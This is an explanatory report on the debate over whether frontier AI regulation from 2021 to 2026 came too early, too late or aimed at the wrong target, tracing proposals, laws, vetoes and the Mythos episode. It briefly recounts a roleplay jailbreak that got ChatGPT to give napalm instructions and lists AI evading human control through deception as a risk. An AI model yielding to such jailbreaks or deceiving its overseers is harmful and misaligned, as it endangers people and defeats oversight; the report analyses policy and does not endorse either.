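# Was the 2021–2023 turn to frontier AI regulation premature, overdue or mis-aimed?

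## The turn to frontier AI regulation and its reversals, 2021 to 2026

Frontier AI regulation means rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, rather than rules for particular uses of AI such as hiring or policing. Until about 2021 it was mostly a research topic. By the end of 2023, a US executive order required developers to report on any model larger than existing ones, the European Union had agreed on a law with extra duties for the most powerful models, and 28 governments had signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. Much of this was soon reversed. California's governor vetoed the most ambitious American bill in September 2024, President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and during 2025 governments began dropping the word "safety" from the names of summits and institutes. Interest in regulation revived in 2026, helped first by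 a model with alarming hacking abilities and then by an election.

Observers have drawn conflicting lessons from these events. Some think the advocates of regulation acted before anyone knew enough to write good rules, and that this hurt their cause. Others think they acted years too late. A third group thinks the timing hardly mattered, because the proposals targeted the wrong harms or the wrong models.

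In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, plus any that would exceed it, so the models it covers change from year to year. Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an AI system, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models.

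### The field before ChatGPT

Long-term AI governance research began as an attempt to prepare for a decision without knowing when it would come. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked what a leading laboratory, its government and everyone else should do if the laboratory saw a path to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion in six to 24 months. He divided the research into the technical landscape (which capabilities might come, and how fast), the politics of AI (among firms, states and publics) and "ideal governance" (the institutions people would want if they could design them).

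Dafoe listed very large dangers: totalitarian rule made stable by surveillance, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. He deliberately gave little practical advice. He declined to tell researchers what to prioritise, and regulation shares one short subsection with public opinion in a document of about fifty pages.

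By January 2022 the field included more applied work. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke 2022) described a spectrum that starts with strategy research, which looks for good high-level goals, and runs through tactics research, policy drafting and advocacy to implementation by civil servants. Clarke guessed that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term, and they agreed little about which concrete goals would do more good than harm. The turn to frontier regulation was a move along that spectrum, from strategy towards drafting and advocacy, and some of the same people made it. Four of the people Dafoe thanked in 2018 (Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Robert Trager) co-wrote the main 2023 proposal.

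ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, gave them an audience. OpenAI had announced an earlier large language model, GPT-3, in May 2020, but over a million people used ChatGPT within five days, according to TIME's review of AI policy in 2023. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. OpenAI publicly favoured licences for powerful models. The EU had announced its AI Act in April 2021 without such models in mind, and now rushed to include them.

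AI researchers also shortened their forecasts. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, cited that shift as one reason to hurry. But the survey measures opinion, and a 13-year shift in one year suggests that opinion was unsettled.

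### The July 2023 proposal

The essay restated a longer white paper with the same main title, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced "frontier AI" as a term for regulators. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note, not every author endorsed every claim.

Anderljung and colleagues' definition is narrower than the one given above. It covers highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one that produces tailored disinformation with little instruction, one with unprecedented offensive cyber abilities, and one that evades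 human control through deception. The first three are examples of misuse and the last of loss of control. The word "could" matters because they did not believe any model of 2023 had reached this level, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

Why would ordinary regulation, sector by sector, not do? Their answer rests on three problems.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that developers cannot reliably predict or detect what a model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as training grows, but particular skills can appear rather suddenly, though the paper acknowledges existing disagreement about how real these jumps are. Users also find new abilities after release. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that asking it to think step by step made it much better at reasoning. If a dangerous skill can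 surface this way, a rule that covers only hospitals or power stations will miss it, because the person who finds it may be anywhere.

The deployment safety problem is that developers may fail to block dangers they know about. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Blocking misuse is harder still because the same paragraph of persuasive text may be advertising or propaganda, depending on context the model doesn't have.

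The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites. Other capabilities spread more slowly. An open equivalent of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took about two years.

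If a developer overlooks a dangerous capability, its safeguards won't be designed to address that capability, and if the model's weights are already public, no regulator can recall them. Anderljung and colleagues concluded from this combination of problems that rules have to cover development as well as use. Someone who thinks capabilities arrive gradually and visibly, or that defences will spread as fast as the models, has much less reason to accept that conclusion. The paper lists the balance between offence and defence among its open questions.

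The remedy had three building blocks:

- Safety standards, which experts, companies and civil society would write together and revise often. An initial set asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders examine the model, tie the decision to release it to the results, and keep watching after release.
- Visibility for regulators, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
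- Mechanisms to secure compliance, on a ladder from voluntary certification, through an authority with the power to fine, up to a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps a licence to develop one.

The standards already contain most elements of a safety framework. Anderljung and colleagues outlined four levels of assessed risk, each with its own rule for release: no special restriction, cautious release with perhaps a year of monitoring, release with strong safeguards, and no release at all. By early 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar plans.

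The paper proposed regulating in stages, though its critics and defenders both tend to remember the licensing. Governments could start work on standards and visibility immediately. Licensing was for the highest-risk activities, and the paper warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 might burden developers disproportionately to the risk. It also cautioned that "premature government action" could lock in bad rules while the science was young. It nevertheless concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not stop governments from starting, because building a regulator takes years and AI progress is fast. Critics who call the paper premature therefore need to specify which part they mean.

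Anderljung and Korinek were also unusually clear about what would change their minds. If small open models came to dominate, policymakers should shift their attention to how people use AI. If systems proved less risky than expected, regulatory burdens should be lighter. If progress slowed, policymakers could wait for harms to appear and then respond.

### A timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, above any model of the time, must tell the government about their plans, their security against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information but no clear power to stop a release. Experts told TIME that Biden had reached the limits of his authority and that anything stronger would need Congress.

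- 1 November 2023: The first AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China are among 28 countries that sign a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Britain turns its AI task force into an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models.

- 8 December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had pushed for lighter treatment of foundation models and lost. Models above 10^25 operations face additional duties. The Act becomes law in 2024.

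- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill that would have bound developers of the largest models, the operators of computing clusters and auditors. He commissions an expert report on what to do instead, which appears in June 2025.

- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

- February 2025: The third summit in the Bletchley series meets in Paris as the AI Action Summit. In the same year Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). India's summit in 2026 is the AI Impact Summit.

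- September 2025 to mid-2026: States legislate anyway. California enacts SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois approves SB 315 in 2026. All of them ask developers for safety frameworks, and all are lighter than SB 1047. Congress considers a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and drops it; in December Trump orders a task force to challenge such laws in court.

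- April to June 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explores government review of such models before release, then settles in June for a voluntary scheme.

- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.

The state laws and the response to Mythos show that regulation did not simply rise and then fall. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that by June 2026 American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the companies' own commitments had converged on writing a safety framework, publishing it, and assessing and mitigating risks. These measures are close to the less demanding parts of the 2023 proposal, but the more demanding ones are missing. CSIS also found that the strictest bills failed while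 those that mirrored what companies already did became law, so the convergence is weaker evidence than it might seem that governments changed anyone's behaviour.

The 2026 midterm election also needs careful interpretation. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the morning after that it had given Trump an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre and its demand for electricity may have no view on loss of control.

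The result does not guarantee a law either. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicted that hearings and demands for documents would come first and that Congress would now be much less likely to displace state AI laws. House Democratic committee leaders had already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours.

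### Timing, target and what would have happened otherwise

The executive order lasted less than fifteen months and SB 1047 never took effect. These outcomes alone do not show that the advocates were early, because a proposal's timing is a separate question from its target and from what would have happened without it.

A proposal is premature if the same proposal, or an improved one, would have done more good at a later date. Judging this requires weighing what people would have learned by waiting against the harm done and the options lost in the meantime. The answer can also depend on whether we judge the proposal by what people knew at the time or by what they learned later. A precaution against a danger with a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2025 may have been sensible in 2023, even though the danger did not arrive.

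Whether a rule has the right target is a separate question from whether it comes at the right time, as the veto of SB 1047 shows. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. If he was right, the same bill would have been as badly aimed in 2027, and a bill with a better test for which models to cover could have been right in 2022. His stated reason may not have been his whole reason, since AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill. But their opposition is no better as evidence that the bill was premature, because companies can be expected to oppose costly rules at any date, perhaps more fiercely once more money is at stake.

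It is harder to know what would have happened without the early push for regulation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, went on to write SB 53, and CSIS traces the computing threshold in most of the state bills back to Biden's order. The dates fit two accounts. The measures that failed in 2024 and 2025 may have served as drafts for the laws that followed, or states and companies might have arrived at published safety frameworks anyway, with the early push mainly giving opponents something to organise against.

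The rescission is even weaker evidence about timing than the veto. An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to, and one signed in 2021 or in the last weeks of 2024 would have been just as easy to rescind on 20 January 2025. Biden had based the reporting duties on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, as Anderljung and Korinek noted, but no law obliged a later president to keep them. The rescission does show that Congress had not written the rules into law and that the presidency had changed hands. To conclude from this that regulation was premature, one also needs the premise that a later order would have survived or that the early one helped bring about its own repeal. The second is a serious claim, but it is about causes and needs its own evidence.

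A reversal would be evidence about the timing of regulation if its backers acted because the danger was still unproven, or because the tests that the rules relied on did not yet exist. Even then, the conclusion might not last. The administration that rescinded Biden's order was considering reviewing models before release about fifteen months later, after Mythos appeared. People who think the turn came too late can take this as proof that the order was needed all along, while those who think it came too early can reply that regulation should have waited until Mythos appeared.

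## The view that it came too early

Most people who think the advocates moved too soon accept that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they argue that in 2023 nobody could demonstrate the danger or say what form it would take. By demanding binding rules anyway, they say, advocates used up credibility and goodwill that would have achieved more later. Other critics opposed the same proposals because they doubt the danger itself, and unless the facts changed, they would have done so later too.

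### What an early push costs

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) stated the complaint about timing most fully. Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, thought there was strong evidence for the risks. But he doubted that almost two years of advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law by, say, 2028 much more likely. He credited advocates with making the issue better known, but expected medium-sized harms to do the same before AI became really dangerous. He also thought the effort had taken a lot of resources.

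Leicht's first worry was that advocates had cried wolf. To justify strict rules for technology that does not exist yet, advocates have to describe vividly what it might do. Policy organisations usually explained that a given disaster might be unlikely but still worth preventing. Leicht thought that in short meetings and press coverage, people took in the dire scenarios and missed these caveats. When the scenarios fail to arrive, officials may disbelieve the next warning, even if it is better founded. His example was biological weapons, which made AI risk tangible but left some decision-makers believing the danger was much closer than it was. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility.

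Supporters of the 2023 proposals can reply that the warnings concerned future models, and that Anderljung and colleagues had said so in writing. Later evidence has also weakened Leicht's example. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, reported on a test of 322 questions about practical virology laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Answering questions is far from making a weapon, but the reassuring evidence of 2024 may soon have become outdated. Leicht's point still has some force, because false alarms can lead people to disbelieve a later warning that is true, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

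A rule against future dangers also burdens companies with reporting duties and paperwork immediately, while its benefit, preventing a disaster, comes years later, and nobody's life noticeably improves in the meantime. Leicht called this a recipe for unpopular policies. Supporters can answer that all prevention works this way, and that the direct burdens were small. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, acknowledged in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public. But Leicht was writing largely about perceived burdens, and these were enough to mobilise people. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, noted open letters against it from the start-up investors Y Combinator and a16z, each backed by hundreds of start-ups, though few of those firms could have afforded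 to train a model that the bill covered.

Leicht expected such opponents to last. Critics of SB 1047, from academics who favour open-source software to smaller AI companies, had largely kept up their opposition even after the bill's author made real concessions. Next time they would already know each other and which attacks worked. Leicht also thought advocates had acquired awkward allies. In Europe, advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but in the last-minute effort to save the Act they ended up alongside a broad coalition whose other demands industry and the right disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray safety as a pretext for slowing AI down. Meanwhile, some civil society groups attacked proposals for extensive testing as a gift to the leading companies.

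Supporters blame the opponents instead. TheZvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, complained that lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" had forced changes to a bill that had passed the California senate overwhelmingly. If commercial interest drove the opposition, waiting would have meant facing it later, when it had more money. A reader's comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that its adoption of some of them was enough to turn Republicans against the whole subject. If so, starting under a Republican president might have alienated Democrats. None of these writers supplied the evidence about the backlash needed to tell which explanation is right.

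Leicht argued that advocates should have built institutions instead. AI safety institutes had gathered expertise and won respect from a broad range of people, and governments could found them with little opposition, because industry worries more about an office's powers than its existence. He would have used the first policy window (a limited period in which public attention and politics make new rules possible) to fund these institutes and write them into law, so that their recommendations would be influential when the next window opened. Where an institute had become controversial, as the American one had, he mostly blamed the regulation around it.

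Several publications have given similar advice. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommended avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate well later. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argued for equipping regulators to learn continuously rather than having them quickly address a few obvious goals. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also saw a danger in ill-conceived early rules, but because it warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks could take decades, it favoured trying out risk management practices early and revising them, alongside research.

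Clark pointed out in 2025, however, that building capacity through a new institute either takes scarce officials away from other work or needs new money, which requires a political deal. A government can also have expertise without authority. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Just Security published a complaint that a government unwilling to regulate the leading laboratories had become dependent on a company with which it was openly at odds. Leicht's disagreement with the 2023 white paper is also easy to exaggerate, because the paper proposed regulating in stages. His criticism applies more to SB 1047.

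### Why the methods of 2023 stopped working

Leicht returned to the subject in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, just after the Paris summit. He argued that advocates had succeeded in 2023 by being the first to explain AI to politicians who knew that they did not understand it, and that the advocates had delivered their warning along with the explanation. His main example was Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly and went on to found the British institute and host the Bletchley summit.

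By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they needed outside experts less. The experts had also taken sides, and an aide could find out with one search where someone had stood on SB 1047. Presenting a proposal in a new way did little to help it if the other party had wanted it a year earlier.

Without that advantage, advocates needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht thought they had very little. People told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not list AI safety among the issues they cared about most. The cause was close enough to the Democrats to suffer Republican retaliation, yet no notable Democrat had campaigned on it. That left what Leicht called "Secret Congress", where both parties quietly pass measures that require no major sacrifice from either, but many safety measures did require one. He attributed the lack of public support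 to an early decision to work through elites, an approach inherited from the effective altruism movement.

He also warned against the temptation to rename safety "security" without changing the agenda, which he expected politicians to see through. He gave the same warning about taking "poisoned wins", such as another fight like SB 1047 in a state legislature, because opponents could then blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause. Some advocates did not want a new message at all. One reader, commenting on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht on LessWrong, defended talking plainly about extinction because it was what he cared about.

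This history does not clearly support waiting. If politicians listen to outside experts only until they have formed their own views, advocates in 2023 had an advantage that would expire whatever they did, which was a reason to use it. Leicht could reply that they should have used it to ask for institutes. Some of his forecasts also look wrong now. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, and thought the fights in the states were not yet worth winning. Three states have since passed frontier laws, and senior House Democrats have demanded incident reports. His view that expert briefings would no longer be enough looks sounder. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalled someone from the national security world laughing at his decade in the field, because no one had cared about AI until Mythos.

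### Clark's lesson from GPT-2

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a related view by examining his own mistakes. In 2019 he worked at OpenAI, which had built GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI publicly warned that it could be misused and at first released only part of the technology. Many people saw this as odd marketing or a breach of academic norms. Five years later, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark compared the warning with what had happened.

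OpenAI had foreseen misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. Clark wrote that all of these happened, but mostly with much better systems that arrived far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he had expected. OpenAI had missed what was probably the most disruptive use, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. He had pictured an attacker as skilled as OpenAI, but misuse spread when the tools became simple enough for anybody to use. He concluded that people who understand a technology may correctly predict what will happen but still have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses predicted harms to justify policy now.

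Holding the model back also provoked a reaction. Other groups built and released models of the same grade, such as Grover and OpenGPT-2, and Clark suspected that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published its own. OpenAI's control would not have lasted anyway, because training became much cheaper. Clark put the original cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000, doubling a public estimate to be careful, and the cost in 2024 at no more than $500. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at about $20. A defender of frontier regulation can accept all this, because a rule for the most capable models shifts to newer models as older ones get cheap. But if a particular level of ability is dangerous, such a rule only helps until that ability becomes cheap too.

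Clark advised advocating a couple of ideas that are good in every future, rather than betting confidently on policies designed for one. He still trusted the idea, from OpenAI's 2019 post, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Within a year there was an example of a bet on one future. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that frontier laws largely assume that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the initial training run on a huge body of data. But companies had begun to get better results by letting models reason for longer when answering. That is a problem for any rule that uses the size of the training run to decide which models to cover, but much less of one for duties to test a model and disclose the results, since those duties make sense however the model acquired its abilities.

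His other argument was that the more a proposal emphasises catastrophic risk, the more authority it tends to give a regulator, and that governments rarely give authority back ("policy is a ratchet"). He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, put obstacles in the way of large open-source models, pause development worldwide and create new compliance bureaucracies. He also thought people who believed they were saving humanity often failed to see how unpopular their ideas were, and might provoke strong opposition.

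The record so far gives the ratchet argument limited support, because Biden's order ended quickly. The argument is stronger for statutes and permanent agencies, which are harder to abolish, but the United States created no federal frontier regulator in these years. The ratchet argument also fits poorly with Leicht's complaint that the early gains were precarious, since the same measure is unlikely to be both too easy and too hard to undo. Supporters of early regulation can add that waiting may also have irreversible effects, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has released them.

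Clark conceded at the end that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving with scale, as he expected. He doubted that anyone had properly calculated how much liberty people would lose to such regulation if the forecasts were right, or how much opportunity they would lose if the forecasts were wrong.

### What Anthropic has argued since

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had waited. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee AI that helped to make biological weapons or acted dangerously on its own, but did not know exactly how such risks would appear or how best to test for them. A law written then, he argued, could easily have created pointless work while missing the worst dangers.

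His evidence was Anthropic's experience with its safety framework. He wrote that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, a very likely outcome was that items of little importance took up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's framework, which was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. His argument is a good one against detailed rules, but it is weaker against a short law that leaves the details to an agency.

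Anthropic therefore backed transparency first, and supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Amodei now thinks Mythos has settled the question of evidence. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to be able to block the release of any that fail. He bases this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Clark has moved in the same direction. CEO Interviews quotes him telling the BBC in 2026 that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", and calling for people to keep control through government policy.

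Someone who asks for evidence and changes his mind when it arrives is being consistent. But a government power to block releases is close to a licence to deploy, one of the strictest options in the 2023 white paper. Amodei also worried that policymakers' first responses in 2026 were at least a year behind AI's progress, which counts against the view that there was time to wait. He is an interested party, since his company would be subject to the rules and its own product is the main evidence for them.

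In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Leicht had predicted a second policy window, when the risks would be more tangible, and by then it appeared to have opened.

### Critics who doubt the danger

In *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025), the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects a premise that Leicht, Clark and Amodei share. The paper examines a draft of the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. The draft lists harms including fraud with cloned voices, malware, bias, malfunctions and lost jobs. The group argues that societies have lived with such problems for decades, that none is really catastrophic, and that frontier models have not fundamentally changed any of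 them. It says protection has to come from rules for particular uses, such as an aviation regulator's standards for AI in flight control, and that a general rule for models would be poorly targeted.

The review also attacked the idea that governments can foresee and prevent the problems of a new technology. The draft report had described a missed opportunity to secure the internet in the 1970s, but in 1975 there was no internet protocol and the Bell monopoly still ran the telephones. The reviewer argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and that incumbent telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published a similar argument from the history of steam power: regulators dealt with specific problems, such as rail safety, as they appeared, and nobody could have predicted many of them.

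One reply, made in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), is that too high a standard of evidence for regulation makes it harder to gather the information that good governance needs. This argument is most persuasive for disclosure duties, because companies hold much of the relevant information, and weaker for licences. Clark had earlier answered another Internet Governance Project paper, which argued that a single machine able to do everything made no sense. He pointed out that companies with tens of billions of dollars were trying to build one. Their ambition doesn't prove that they can, but it makes it risky for a regulator to rule out the possibility.

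Later events have weakened part of the sceptics' case. About a year after the review found no game-changing effect on malware and similar attacks, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. That is a developer's claim about its own product, but even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a prominent opponent of regulation, conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". The sceptics' point that AI also helps defenders has held up better, since Mozilla and other companies used early access to Mythos to find and patch flaws. The review accepted that governments could usefully anticipate events three or four years ahead, and Mythos appeared less than three years after Anderljung and colleagues named exceptional hacking ability as a danger in July 2023.

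### What follows if no warning comes

Leicht's case for waiting depends on the danger growing fairly smoothly, so that smaller harms give a visible warning before the great ones. He conceded that his argument is less persuasive if capabilities jump instead. Eleven weeks later he sounded less sure that the warning would come. Nuclear power lost political support after the Three Mile Island accident, but he wrote that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and that the first serious accident might itself be the catastrophe.

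Ball, writing before the veto of SB 1047, was more confident. He thought waiting would be disastrous only if three things were true: models would leap from near harmlessness to catastrophic ability, nobody would keep those models under control, and governments would stay indifferent for the six to 18 months in which this happened. He found the leap believable, but he expected developers to monitor their users and to test models before releasing weights, and frightened governments to act fast, as they had in the pandemic. But supporters of the bill need not believe that all three are likely. If each had an independent one-in-three chance, the chance of all three would still be nearly 4%, which is a lot for a catastrophe. Ball did not oppose every rule. He told the Lawfare podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*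 (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed statutes that cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

Mythos partly tested these expectations, and Ball's held up fairly well. The model's hacking ability came as a shock, but Anthropic restricted access to the model and the government took the matter seriously. However, the government did not respond with the carefully tailored law that Ball had hoped evidence would produce. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) described how the White House set up a voluntary process for reviewing models in early June, banned worldwide access to Mythos less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. They feared that future surprises would leave officials to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. They still preferred to begin with voluntary reviews through CAISI, but wanted the government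 to hire experts and prepare standards immediately, without waiting for Congress.

If no second window opens in time, the credibility that advocates saved by waiting is worth little. Leicht reverses his own verdict in that case, writing that if advocates believed 2023 was their only chance to get the necessary rules, they had not acted too early and arguably should have pushed harder.

The condition can also hold for one danger but not another. Leicht and Phillips-Robins considered Mythos a fairly easy case because defenders might need only a few weeks of private access to repair their software. Defences against biological threats, such as vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen surveillance and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, all take much longer to put in place. If they are to be ready when a model can help someone make a pathogen, governments have to pay for them while such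 a model is still only predicted.

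## The view that it came too late

Laws, like vaccines, take years to prepare. Legislators have to agree on them, and governments have to find officials who understand AI and outside experts who can check whether companies comply. People who think frontier regulation came too late argue that, because of this delay, the advocates of 2023 already had less time than they needed, and that the real mistake was doing too little with the time they had.

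### How long a law takes

In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, estimated how long a new law would take to affect AI companies. Even if a bill already had passionate support from both parties, Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write detailed rules, and companies would get a few months to comply. On this optimistic schedule, a bill introduced in May 2025 would start to change companies' behavior around October 2027. But the support did not exist, and Green-Lowe thought a mass movement might take three years to build, which moved the date to some time in 2030.

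The same arithmetic can be run backwards from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. On the optimistic 29-month schedule, Congress would have had to take up a popular bill by November 2023. If advocates first needed three years to win support, they would have had to begin in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The July 2023 white paper was therefore years late unless nearly everyone already agreed with it, in which case it came just in time.

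These figures are rough, and governments sometimes move faster. The White House set up voluntary reviews about two months after Mythos appeared. But it then banned worldwide access to the model and lifted the ban within weeks, the kind of improvisation that preparation is supposed to prevent.

If preparing for a danger takes longer than the time between proof of it and the harm, anyone who waits for proof will face the harm unprotected until the preparations are finished. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally well to dangers that never arrive. Justifying a particular law also requires a forecast of when the danger will come and a judgement about what preparing for it is worth.

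Green-Lowe also wanted to move quickly because he thought rules had to take effect while AI companies were still small enough for the government to control. Once the armed forces rely on a company's software to command their weapons, a threat to shut the company down is hard to believe. The complaint in 2026 that Washington had come to depend on Anthropic while openly quarrelling with it suggests this worry was reasonable.

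### Brundage's deadline

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper, said in late 2024 that companies would almost certainly build AI that outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He concluded that the United States needed comprehensive regulation by the end of 2025, "if not earlier". In early 2026, he judged in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the country was well behind and had lost a lot of valuable time.

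California and New York had passed laws by then, but he thought lobbying had weakened them too much. SB 53 made a developer publish a safety policy but did not require the policy to be good. The RAISE Act would require a detailed policy from 2027, but he thought this still allowed "detailed garbage". No outsider had to check whether a company followed its own policy.

Brundage's clearest example of lost time is the shortage of auditors. In early 2026 there were too few qualified people to examine hundreds of AI companies for a full range of risks. He argued that an earlier legal requirement would have created demand for audits, so auditing organisations could have grown during 2025. Instead, he expected them to cover a few dozen companies at most, and only a narrow set of risks. He believed that even the 70th most capable company might pose significant risks within a year or so, but he was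 concentrating on the 7th and was not sure he would succeed even there.

But an audit requirement in 2023 would have faced an even worse shortage, and might have produced hasty audits that reassured people without finding much. Much would have depended on whether legislators phased it in. Brundage also has a stake in the matter, since he runs AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies.

Some of the other losses he listed had little to do with regulating developers. The United States and other countries had cut public health spending instead of ordering vaccines in advance or making far-UVC, a form of germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheaper. Hardly anyone had begun systematically repairing open-source software, an omission that Mythos made look serious within months. But governments could have paid for all of this without passing any frontier AI law, so these examples support early preparation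 in general more than they support the proposals of 2023.

Brundage's new aim was to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower world would have allowed, and he was not certain even this was possible. He objected to the saying that nothing happens in an election year, because he thought believing it would make it true. But his account does not show that a bigger push in 2023 would have led to a better outcome in 2025. He blamed industry lobbying and new political funds devoted to stopping regulation, and Leicht would say that the early push helped to mobilise these opponents.

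### Research and advocacy

Green-Lowe thought the people worried about AI had caused much of the delay themselves. He estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, which he thought was backwards. In his view, the main problem was that a company that releases a model too early takes most of the profit, while other people bear most of the harm. He thought researchers had already described this incentive well enough, and that changing it required people to meet politicians, draft bills and build coalitions.

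A common defence of research was that nobody yet knew which policies would help. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 there was no excuse for being tentative, because even a weak rule would be better than none. At a minimum, he wanted developers to have to consult somebody else, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model.

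He estimated that a strict version of his policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. For comparison, he valued a human life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion.

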